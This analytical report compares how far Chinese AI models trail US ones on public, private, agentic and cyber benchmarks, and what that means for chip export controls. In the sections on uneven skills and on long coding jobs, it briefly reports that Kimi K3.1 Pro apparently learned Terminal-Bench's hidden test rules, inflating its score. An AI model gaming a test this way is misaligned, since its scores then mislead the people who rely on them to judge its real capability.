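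Even with these doubts, CAISI's results are good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind than DeepSeek's own tests suggested. Opus 4.6 was well ahead on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of two months. The eight-month figure is less certain because it depends on how much weight each field gets.

DeepSeek did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so training for public tests can't alone explain the gap between its public and held-out scores. CAISI's scores for GPT-5.4 mini also suggest a different explanation.

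| Test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95% | 93% | 96% |

GPT-5.4 mini has the same weaknesses as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are close to Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics and far behind it on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek scored three points higher than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, which is within the margin of error. It should have scored lower if its public scores had been much more inflated than GPT-5.4 mini's. OpenAI may have tuned its small model for public tests as well, and CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for it. Still, a model can do well on short, well-defined questions and badly on harder work simply because it is less capable, even if it never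 saw leaked questions.

This fits the follower reading's description of Chinese models, but not necessarily its explanation. OpenAI could afford to train a larger model but made a small one to sell it cheaply. DeepSeek may also have wanted a low price, or it may have been short of chips or money, and the scores are consistent with either.

A PortBench score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be more useful than further argument about V4 Pro. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro exactly six months after GPT-5.5 came out, and because its weights are now public, CAISI could run it privately. A score near GPT-5.5's 78% would mean a Chinese lab had matched that model within six months on a test it could not have trained on. A score in the forties would mean the progress on public leaderboards since April had not carried over to the kind of work PortBench tests.

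## Independent private and fresh tests

Researchers outside government also run tests with private questions, and some have tested newer Chinese models than CAISI has. On most of these tests, as on CAISI's held-out tests, Chinese models trail US models by more than they do on public benchmarks, but the gap varies greatly by skill.

### The 17-benchmark study

The broadest comparison, *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026), was posted on 28 May. It reports that open models lag by 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones, based on about 110 measurements on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Ihle also runs one of the private tests, WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unfamiliar machine-learning problems.

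For each benchmark, Ihle set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed some of the same thresholds. The two releases were 130 days apart, so each of those crossings counts as a lag of 4.3 months, dated to January 2025. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, Ihle counts the pair only once.

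The lag was shortest around the time of R1 and then grew, on both private and public tests. The two groups share no tests, so their agreement makes the trend more believable, though Ihle doesn't regard it as proof. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open models gives almost the same results from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then the Chinese lag is notably longer, presumably because the best open models came from other countries.

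Ihle's estimate of 8–10 months measures something slightly different from the backward-looking lags of Epoch AI or Raschka. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50%, up from its predecessor's 20%, and the American frontier rose steadily from 25% a year ago to 50% six months ago. The backward-looking lag is six months. Ihle's method also counts the lower thresholds that the new model passed, so its lags run from six to 12 months and average nine. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, Ihle acknowledged that the model itself was less than ten months behind but had closed a gap that had lasted about ten months.

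The two groups of benchmarks also differ in who produced the scores. Outside testers ran all eight private benchmarks. For the public benchmarks, developers themselves reported about 70% of the GSM8K scores and every open-model score that counted for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. If developers report their best results, the public lag will look too short even without leaked questions. Ihle also had Claude Opus 4.7 initially judge which crossings to count, and overruled it only to include more of them.

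### ARC-AGI

In the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few examples of a pattern in coloured grids and must apply the pattern to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic concepts that children typically acquire before age four, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

In March 2026 Chinese models did badly on this test. Kimi K2.5 scored 12%, GLM-5 scored 5% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 4%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 69%. The table gives some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which had no entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro or the full version of GLM-5.3 as of 20 November.

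| Model | Country | Date listed | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | US | 9 July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July 2026 | 60.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 24 July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 26 August 2026 | 65.8% | – |
| GPT-6 | US | 2 September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | US | 21 September 2026 | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | China | 17 October 2026 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
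| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | 9 November 2026 | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Chinese models have gained ground on ARC-AGI-2 since March, and the test's ceiling doesn't explain all of it. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times Kimi K2.5's. In July, GPT-5.6's odds were about eight times Kimi K3's, and in October GPT-6's were about five times DeepSeek's. But the lag in months is still substantial. K3 scored lower than Opus 4.6, so it was at least five months behind. DeepSeek's October model scored below the 85% of GPT-5.5, which came out in April, so it was almost six months behind or more.

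Kimi K3's results also allow a rough check for leaked questions. ARC Prize reports that K3 passed roughly 68 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles, or 57%, compared with 60.4% on the semi-private set. If K3 had memorised the public puzzles, it should have done noticeably better on them. With 120 puzzles, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so this comparison could miss a small advantage. K3's score varied much more with reasoning effort, falling to 12.4% at the lowest setting.

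#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments where a model must work out the rules by acting. In spring 2026 no model did well on it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September GPT-6 had solved nearly all of it.

DeepSeek's 5.8% in October was therefore 94 points behind the best American score, but its backward-looking lag was only three to six months, because American models had passed 5.8% between May and 9 July. When a capability improves this suddenly, the backward-looking lag is almost useless for predicting how long the follower will take to catch up. Ihle's method has the same limitation because it can't count a threshold until an open model passes it.

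Models from several American companies also scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 10%, and an open model from Meta got 0.42%. These companies can buy the chips that export controls deny to China, and xAI's Grok 4 used more training compute than any other model in Luong's 2025 comparison. A very low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a lab lacks chips.

Some of the difference may come from the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI then ran the model with software that kept its reasoning and summarised older material, and claimed a higher score than Opus 5's 30%. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without developers' own settings is fairer. Its leaderboard now accepts two set-ups, one where the model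 carries forward its own notes and one that preserves its reasoning. DeepSeek might also gain from a better harness, but it would need an enormous improvement to match GPT-6.

### Mathematics, law and office work

The lag is also long in difficult mathematics, as K3's early FrontierMath results suggested. FrontierMath problems are original and can take a specialist hours or days. On Tier 4, the hardest tier, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so these scores correspond to roughly 16 and 37 correct answers. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

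Older results from two other private tests were similar. In 2025, open models had not matched OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, although R1 had caught up with o1-preview on several other benchmarks in 4.3 months. SimpleBench asks common-sense questions, including some trick questions. In November 2025, the top eight models on its leaderboard were all American, so no Chinese model there scored above 56%. The leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76%, and nine human volunteers averaged 84%.

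Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

But Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on some private tests. On AA-Briefcase, where models make spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents from large collections of files, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1,543 on a chess-style scale, between Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. K3 met 51% of the graders' specific requirements, against 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol.

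Vals AI, another independent tester, tests models on professional work. *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), by the investment firm Gradient, compared K3's results with those of American models. K3 scored 71.6% at extracting answers from long credit agreements, almost level with Fable 5's 71.8%. On legal research it scored 44.2%, well below Claude Opus 5's 55.3%. On medical coding, which means assigning standard codes to treatments, Opus 5 ranked first and K3 18th. Gradient concluded that K3 matches frontier models at procedures a computer can check but not at expert judgment.

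Kimi K3.1 Pro was even more uneven than K3. According to Vals AI, its score on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from K3's 17% to 64%, while its score fell from 46% to 38% on legal research and from 33% to 25% on tax work. Some of the Terminal-Bench gain may come from the hidden test rules that K3.1 Pro appears to have learned. Even so, a general improvement in capability should not have lowered its legal and tax scores.

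Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports results on a separate tax test, in which an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and K3 passed none. None of these models can do the work reliably, and because their scores are all so low, the test is a poor measure of the gap between the US and China.

### Why private tests may overstate the gap

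Ihle, Epoch AI and METR (which measures the length of tasks that models can complete) test open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions from Chinese developers. If a host has a bug or takes shortcuts in running the model, the model does worse than it should. American models run on their developers' own services, so hosting problems can lower only the Chinese models' scores.

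Vals AI tested how much hosting affects scores by running the same open-weight models through their developers' services and through three outside hosts, on 165 tasks. Each host's overall accuracy was within the margin of error of the developer's. But K3 scored 60.6% on legal tasks through one host, Baseten, and 75.8% through its developer, Moonshot. Bad hosting could easily distort one result, but it probably doesn't explain a lag of several months across many tests.

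American companies have also seen some of the private questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. In an early test, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the withheld set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from OpenAI's access, but the results show no sign of one. Anthropic didn't have that access, and its models are also far ahead of K3.

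Testing American companies' models on ARC's semi-private puzzles also sends the puzzles to those companies' servers, while open Chinese models are tested on outside hosts. *How far behind are open models?* notes that any resulting leak would help only the closed models and make the gap look larger than it is. There is no evidence that American companies have trained on these puzzles.

Testers also tend to run more American models, which gives American labs more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. Suppose a tester runs five equally good American models and one Chinese model, and each score has a standard error of three points. On average, the best American score will be 3.5 points too high, while the Chinese score will be right. If the frontier gains two points a month, this luck adds almost two months to the measured lag. Ihle acknowledges the bias but does not correct for it.

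Missing Chinese results can have a similar effect. If a tester skips the Chinese model that would have passed a threshold first, the measured lag extends until a later Chinese model passes it. Ihle excluded thresholds where an important model seemed to be missing, though that took some guesswork.

### Why they may understate it

Developers can prepare for private tests, as for public ones, by training models on similar tasks. Real work is more varied, and often nobody can say exactly what a correct result would look like. Ihle suspects that the gap is larger in real work than on private tests, partly because the big American labs have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. This is plausible, but Ihle calls it speculation.

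Scores also leave out how long a model took and how many steps it needed. On AA-Briefcase, K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Moonshot's slow service accounts for part of the difference, but K3 also needed more steps. scaling01 argues that ignoring this kind of inefficiency, along with the size of the models, makes the gap look too small. Inefficiency is especially relevant to export controls because a model that needs more computing per task is harder for a country with few chips to run.

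### Leakage, difficulty or skill

In Ihle's study, the Chinese lag is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. If the frontier gains two points a month on a public test, leaked questions would have to raise Chinese scores by eight points more than American ones to explain that difference. Some Chinese models' scores have been inflated by that much, but broad comparisons found similar inflation in both countries. K3's results on the public and semi-private ARC puzzles don't suggest much leakage either.

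Private tests are often harder, which can widen a gap in points but shouldn't by itself lengthen a lag in months. If capability were a single quantity, a Chinese model as capable as an American model from six months ago would match it on both easy and hard tests, so both would give a lag of six months. Hard tests can give a longer lag only if they require skills that easy tests don't.

Differences in skill are the best explanation, though leaks and self-reported scores probably contribute. Ihle found the longest lags in a group of three reasoning tests, all private, so the study can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of the skill. K3's results separate the two better because they vary so much among private tests. K3 was close to the best model at office work and at extracting facts from contracts, but far behind in research mathematics. If privacy were the main cause, K3 should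 have lagged on all of these tests.

The reasons Chinese labs are weaker at particular skills are less clear. Gradient attributes the gap to expert data, and estimates that American labs spend at least $10–15 billion a year on having doctors, lawyers and other specialists teach their models. If that is right, this spending explains much of the gap in professional work, and selling China more chips would not close it. But Gradient invests in companies that would benefit from demand for such expertise, and the test results are less consistent than its explanation implies. On Vals AI's tax test, Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max scored 40%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 32%, even though Fable 5.2 led the overall Vals index.

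Testers could separate these explanations by writing one large set of questions, dividing it at random and publishing only half. New models from both countries would then take both halves. If scores fell more for Chinese models than for American ones between the published half and the private half, leaked questions or practice on the published ones would be the likely reason.

Another useful experiment would be a private test of skills at which Chinese models already do well, such as answering short science questions. If they lagged by 4–6 months on it, that would mean keeping tests private explains little of the longer lags on other tests. A lag of 8–10 months would mean that public science scores had overstated the Chinese models' ability.

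## Agentic and long tasks

Kimi K3's strong results in office work fit poorly with one popular version of the follower reading, in which Chinese models match American ones on static questions but fall behind on long agentic tasks. Only Claude Fable 5 scored higher than K3 on AA-Briefcase, an agentic test with private tasks.

There is still good reason to expect a larger gap on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and another 99%. Few tests could distinguish them on single steps. Over 200 steps, if any mistake ruins the task, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the gap needn't grow that fast.

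Training for long tasks also takes a lot of compute. Models learn them largely through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which they practice tasks. A model may generate millions of tokens before it passes or fails a long task, so each attempt uses far more compute than an attempt at a short question. If a chip shortage holds Chinese labs back anywhere, it should hold them back on long tasks.

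### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposes the time horizon as a measure of this ability. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

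P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When agents can complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. A task has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

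The hours should not be taken literally, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

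The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift American and Chinese horizons together, so the ratio of two models' horizons is more trustworthy than either horizon alone.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi on METR's tasks

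In June 2025 METR published results for four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The table compares some of them with American models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 6.0 |
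| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 18 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 27 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 | 3.8 |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. R1-0528, an update of R1, falls between the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which puts it six to seven months behind. The original R1 was three to four months behind, which is no more than the 130-day lag Raschka measured for it on a broad index. So in early 2025, DeepSeek's lag on agentic work was not obviously longer than its general lag.

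DeepSeek's results are weaker on the 80% horizons. R1-0528's was slightly shorter than R1's and about the same as those of American models from eight to 11 months earlier. That suggests the update could sometimes do longer tasks but was no more dependable on short ones. The margins of error are very wide, though. R1-0528's 50% horizon could be anywhere from 13 to 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon from one to 11 minutes.

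METR may also have underestimated these models. It spent about one working day per model adjusting the software that ran them, less than it had spent on some earlier models. But it expected all of them except Qwen2.5-72B to gain little from a larger token budget.

METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its results in November 2025. In *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, forum user louismegatron examined METR's task-by-task records for jobs that take people more than an hour. Beyond a certain length, Kimi almost always failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded. This is the most direct support for the claim that Chinese models fall behind as tasks get longer, but both American models came out after K2 Thinking, so some gap was to be expected.

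METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks. As of August 2026, it had listed no Chinese model on that set, so it had no comparable figure for K3. The new tasks are becoming too easy for the best models, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

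### Agentic gaps that closed quickly

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from SemiAnalysis. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took in each era to match the first leading closed model. The tests for the first era were short questions and simple programming problems, and those for the second were hard mathematics and expert knowledge. The third era's tests are agentic tasks in software engineering, command-line work, web research and banking customer service.

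| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months, if the later times are half as long |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues describe the catch-up time as halving with each era, which is roughly right for K2.6 but overstates the speedup for GLM-5.2. The open model that caught up in the first era came from Meta, so the trend is not purely Chinese. Still, if agentic work were a particular weakness of the Chinese labs, they should have taken longer to catch up in the third era than in the second.

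The six months for GLM-5.2 match CAISI's estimate, although CAISI used a mixture of agentic tests and short questions.

Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite about five weeks after Fable 5's release. SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that long delays between training and release are not new, in response to the objection that American models are now older at release because labs spend longer on safety testing. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, while Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it probably finished training Mythos.

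A more serious problem is that the comparison starts from the first model of each era, and matching that model is not the same as matching the frontier, which keeps moving. American labs released a leading model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. R1-0528 therefore took about as long as two American releases to catch up, K2.6 about three, and GLM-5.2 between three and four. The Chinese labs caught up in fewer months, but not in fewer American releases.

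A near-tie can be brief. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's main index. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### Mixed results on the longest coding jobs

Task length by itself doesn't predict where Chinese models do badly. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.2 on several long tasks. On FrontierSWE, whose projects take from hours to dozens of hours, it scored 74.4%, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks include building a compiler, it scored half as much as Opus 4.8.

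Results on tests of tool use were just as uneven. GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas but was well behind on Tool-Decathlon. It also trailed Opus 4.8 by about ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a static test, but by only one point on FrontierSWE, so long tasks cannot be its only weakness.

K3.1 Pro differs from K3 mainly in its extra post-training, so it is a better test of whether a lack of compute keeps Chinese labs from building good agents. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that this training covered hundreds of kinds of task. The model seems to have learned the hidden test rules, which may explain part of its large gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

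There is no similar evidence against K3.1 Pro's result on GDPval-AA, a ranking based on realistic work tasks. Its rating was 1,846, which is 312 points above K3's and 20 below Claude Opus 5.5's, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Extra compute seems to have produced a much better agent, which supports the view that chips matter. But Moonshot evidently had that compute, so whatever shortage it faced did not prevent this kind of training.

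### What a steady lag means in task length

Time horizons grow exponentially, so a lag in months corresponds to a ratio between task lengths. If horizons double every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

scaling01 puts the current doubling time for software tasks at about four months. An eight-month lag is then two doublings, or a fourfold difference in task length. With a doubling every seven months, METR's older estimate, the same lag would be only a 2.2-fold difference.

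The table shows what happens if the lag stays at eight months and horizons double every four. The starting lengths are illustrative.

| | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| In four months | 16 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| In eight months | 32 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |

The lag stayed at eight months while the absolute distance between the two models quadrupled. Whether that counts as falling behind depends on the purpose of the controls. If they are meant to give American defenders a head start, the defenders still get eight months. If they are meant to let American companies do valuable work that Chinese models can't, the range of such work keeps growing.

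Faster progress also means that the follower has to shorten its lag just to keep the same ratio between the leader's time horizon and its own. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, an eight-month lag has to fall to about four and a half months for the leader's horizon to stay 2.2 times as long. A shorter lag therefore doesn't always mean a smaller gap in what the models can do.

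However, equal ratios between time horizons can reflect unequal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. DeepSeek's horizons of 18 to 31 minutes are at the upper end of that flat stretch, so the differences among them mean little. o3's horizon of 92 minutes is beyond it, so its threefold lead over R1-0528 was a bigger difference than the same ratio would have been on shorter tasks.

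### Running a cheaper model twice

A less reliable model can make up some of the difference by trying again. louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match the best American ones on METR's tasks "by simply running twice", and would still be cheaper. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

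METR's figures suggest that two independent attempts by R1-0528 would succeed about as often as one attempt by o3. A curve through R1-0528's 50% and 80% time horizons gives it about a 33% chance of completing a 92-minute task, where o3 has a 50% chance. With two attempts, R1-0528's chance of at least one success would be 55%. On a 20-minute task, a second attempt would raise its chance from 57% to 81%, compared with 80% for a single attempt by o3.

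Even on this favourable calculation, two attempts were not enough for Kimi K2 Thinking to match Opus 4.5 at the task length where Opus succeeds half the time. A commenter objected that attempts at the same task are unlikely to be independent. louismegatron checked METR's task-level records, agreed that the method was flawed, and pointed to long tasks that Kimi almost always fails, where even many attempts would not help much.

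METR's data on GPT-5 show how much the assumption matters. On tasks near its horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, one attempt solves 50% of all the tasks and two attempts solve 58%, while the formula predicts 75% for two. No number of attempts would solve more than two-thirds.

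Repeated attempts are a fair comparison only if the user can tell which attempt worked. METR's scoring program can identify the successful attempt, but the person who needs the work done may not be able to. A programmer with good tests can run the model twice and keep the version that passes. A client with two conflicting legal memos may have no way to choose between them, and picking one at random is no better than asking once.

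The American model should also get the same budget. By Willison's figures, K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so two attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus 5.5 if each attempt uses the same number of tokens, but token use often differs. The Decoder describes GLM-5.2 as one of the least efficient models in its class because it uses so many tokens. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase. K3 got a much higher score for the money, but a buyer could not have run it twice for the price of one Opus 4.8 attempt.

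### Long tasks and a shortage of chips

For judging export controls, the relevant measure is chip use rather than dollar cost. A second attempt at a task takes about as much computing as the first, so a country that makes up for weaker models with extra attempts uses more of the chips it is short of. The best comparison would be chip-hours per solved task, but American companies don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to calculate it.

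Long tasks can be expensive to run. *MirrorCode*, a test that Epoch AI built with METR, requires a model to recreate a whole program without seeing its code. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, but one MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer two to 17 weeks without AI.

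A Chinese lab would need only a small fraction of its training compute for such an attempt, by a rough calculation. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to 凤凰网, and each of those parameters requires about two arithmetic operations. An attempt that used all ten billion tokens MirrorCode allows would therefore need about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or one seven-thousandth of Luong's estimate for training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The true figure would probably be lower, because agents reread much of their earlier work and software can store the results of processing it.

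China therefore has easily enough computing to make hundreds of very long attempts at the problems its government or labs care about most. It would have much more trouble offering them to millions of customers. In training, 10,000 practice attempts of this length would take more computing than Qwen3-Max's whole training run. Labs train models mostly on shorter tasks, but the calculation shows why chips should matter more as the tasks get longer.

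### Static against agentic, or public against private

Chinese models have both small and large gaps on every combination of agentic or non-agentic and public or private tests. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that they are weak mainly at agentic work, or that their good scores come from leaked questions and practice on public tests.

| Type of test | A small gap | A larger gap |
|---|---|---|
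| Public, short answers | GPQA Diamond: DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%, Opus 4.6 91% | Humanity's Last Exam: GLM-5.2 about ten points behind Opus 4.8 |
| Private, short answers | Credit agreements: K3 71.6%, Fable 5 71.8% | FrontierMath Tier 4: K3 39%, best American models near 90% |
| Public, agentic | SemiAnalysis composite: K3 ahead of Fable 5 | CTF-Archive-Diamond: DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, GPT-5.5 71% |
| Private, agentic | AA-Briefcase: K3 1,543, Fable 5 1,574 | PortBench: GLM-5.2 42%, Opus 4.8 61% |

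The split between public and private tests describes the gap better than the split between agentic and other tests. Ihle found a lag about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, while GLM-5.2's lag was six months on both SemiAnalysis's agentic tests and CAISI's mixed ones. K3's worst result in the table is in mathematics, on questions with definite answers, and one of its best is on long office tasks. The claim that the gap is wider on agentic work was more plausible in late 2025, when K2 Thinking was failing METR's longest tasks.

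The kind of skill a test requires explains more than either distinction, and a model's skills seem to depend partly on what its lab trained it to do. K3.1 Pro improved enormously at command-line work while its scores in law and tax fell. A chip shortage could produce this unevenness, because a lab with few chips must choose more carefully what to train for. But labs with plenty of chips also specialise. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents while OpenAI and Google were competing on reasoning tests.

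Interconnects predicts that closed labs will next pull ahead on tasks that people do with agents at work, because those labs can train on feedback from their own users. Chip supply affects this advantage indirectly, since it can limit how many users a lab serves. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked the capacity to serve them, so it couldn't learn from their feedback.

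## Cyber tests

Hacking tests are agentic tasks with unusually clear results, because a program checks whether the attack worked and a model gets no credit for describing a failed attack persuasively. The harder tests are also long, and Chinese developers used to have little reason to train models for them because the developers seldom advertised their scores. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 had no dedicated hacking test, and CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2.

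That changed in August 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two public hacking tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Earlier scores are less likely to reflect training for the test.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

A week after K3's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model based on two tests.

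ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model has to build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The test has 16 milestones, from minor effects to full control of the target, and a model's score is the share of available milestones it reaches.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens each.

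| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It is higher than any score in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 from the same month, in which Claude Mythos Preview led with 57%. The K3 comparison therefore probably included newer American models. The set-up may also have changed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one assessment and 24% in the other.

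Chance can't explain the ExploitBench gap. A model that fails to gain full control of any of 41 targets might still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, but not one near 50%. The network result is less precise, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%.

If the observed rates are right, K3 needs ten attempts for each success on the network and the best American model needs about 1.4. An attacker can tell which attempt worked, so repeated attempts could make up for much of that difference, though they might fail against a real company. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had included a path for the attacker to find. Real defenders could respond to the first failed attempt, so the test may overstate the ability of an unreliable model more than that of a reliable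 one.

The assessment also uses item response theory to give K3 an overall hacking rating. That rating is based only on ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. The other models' ratings are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so K3's has a wider margin of error.

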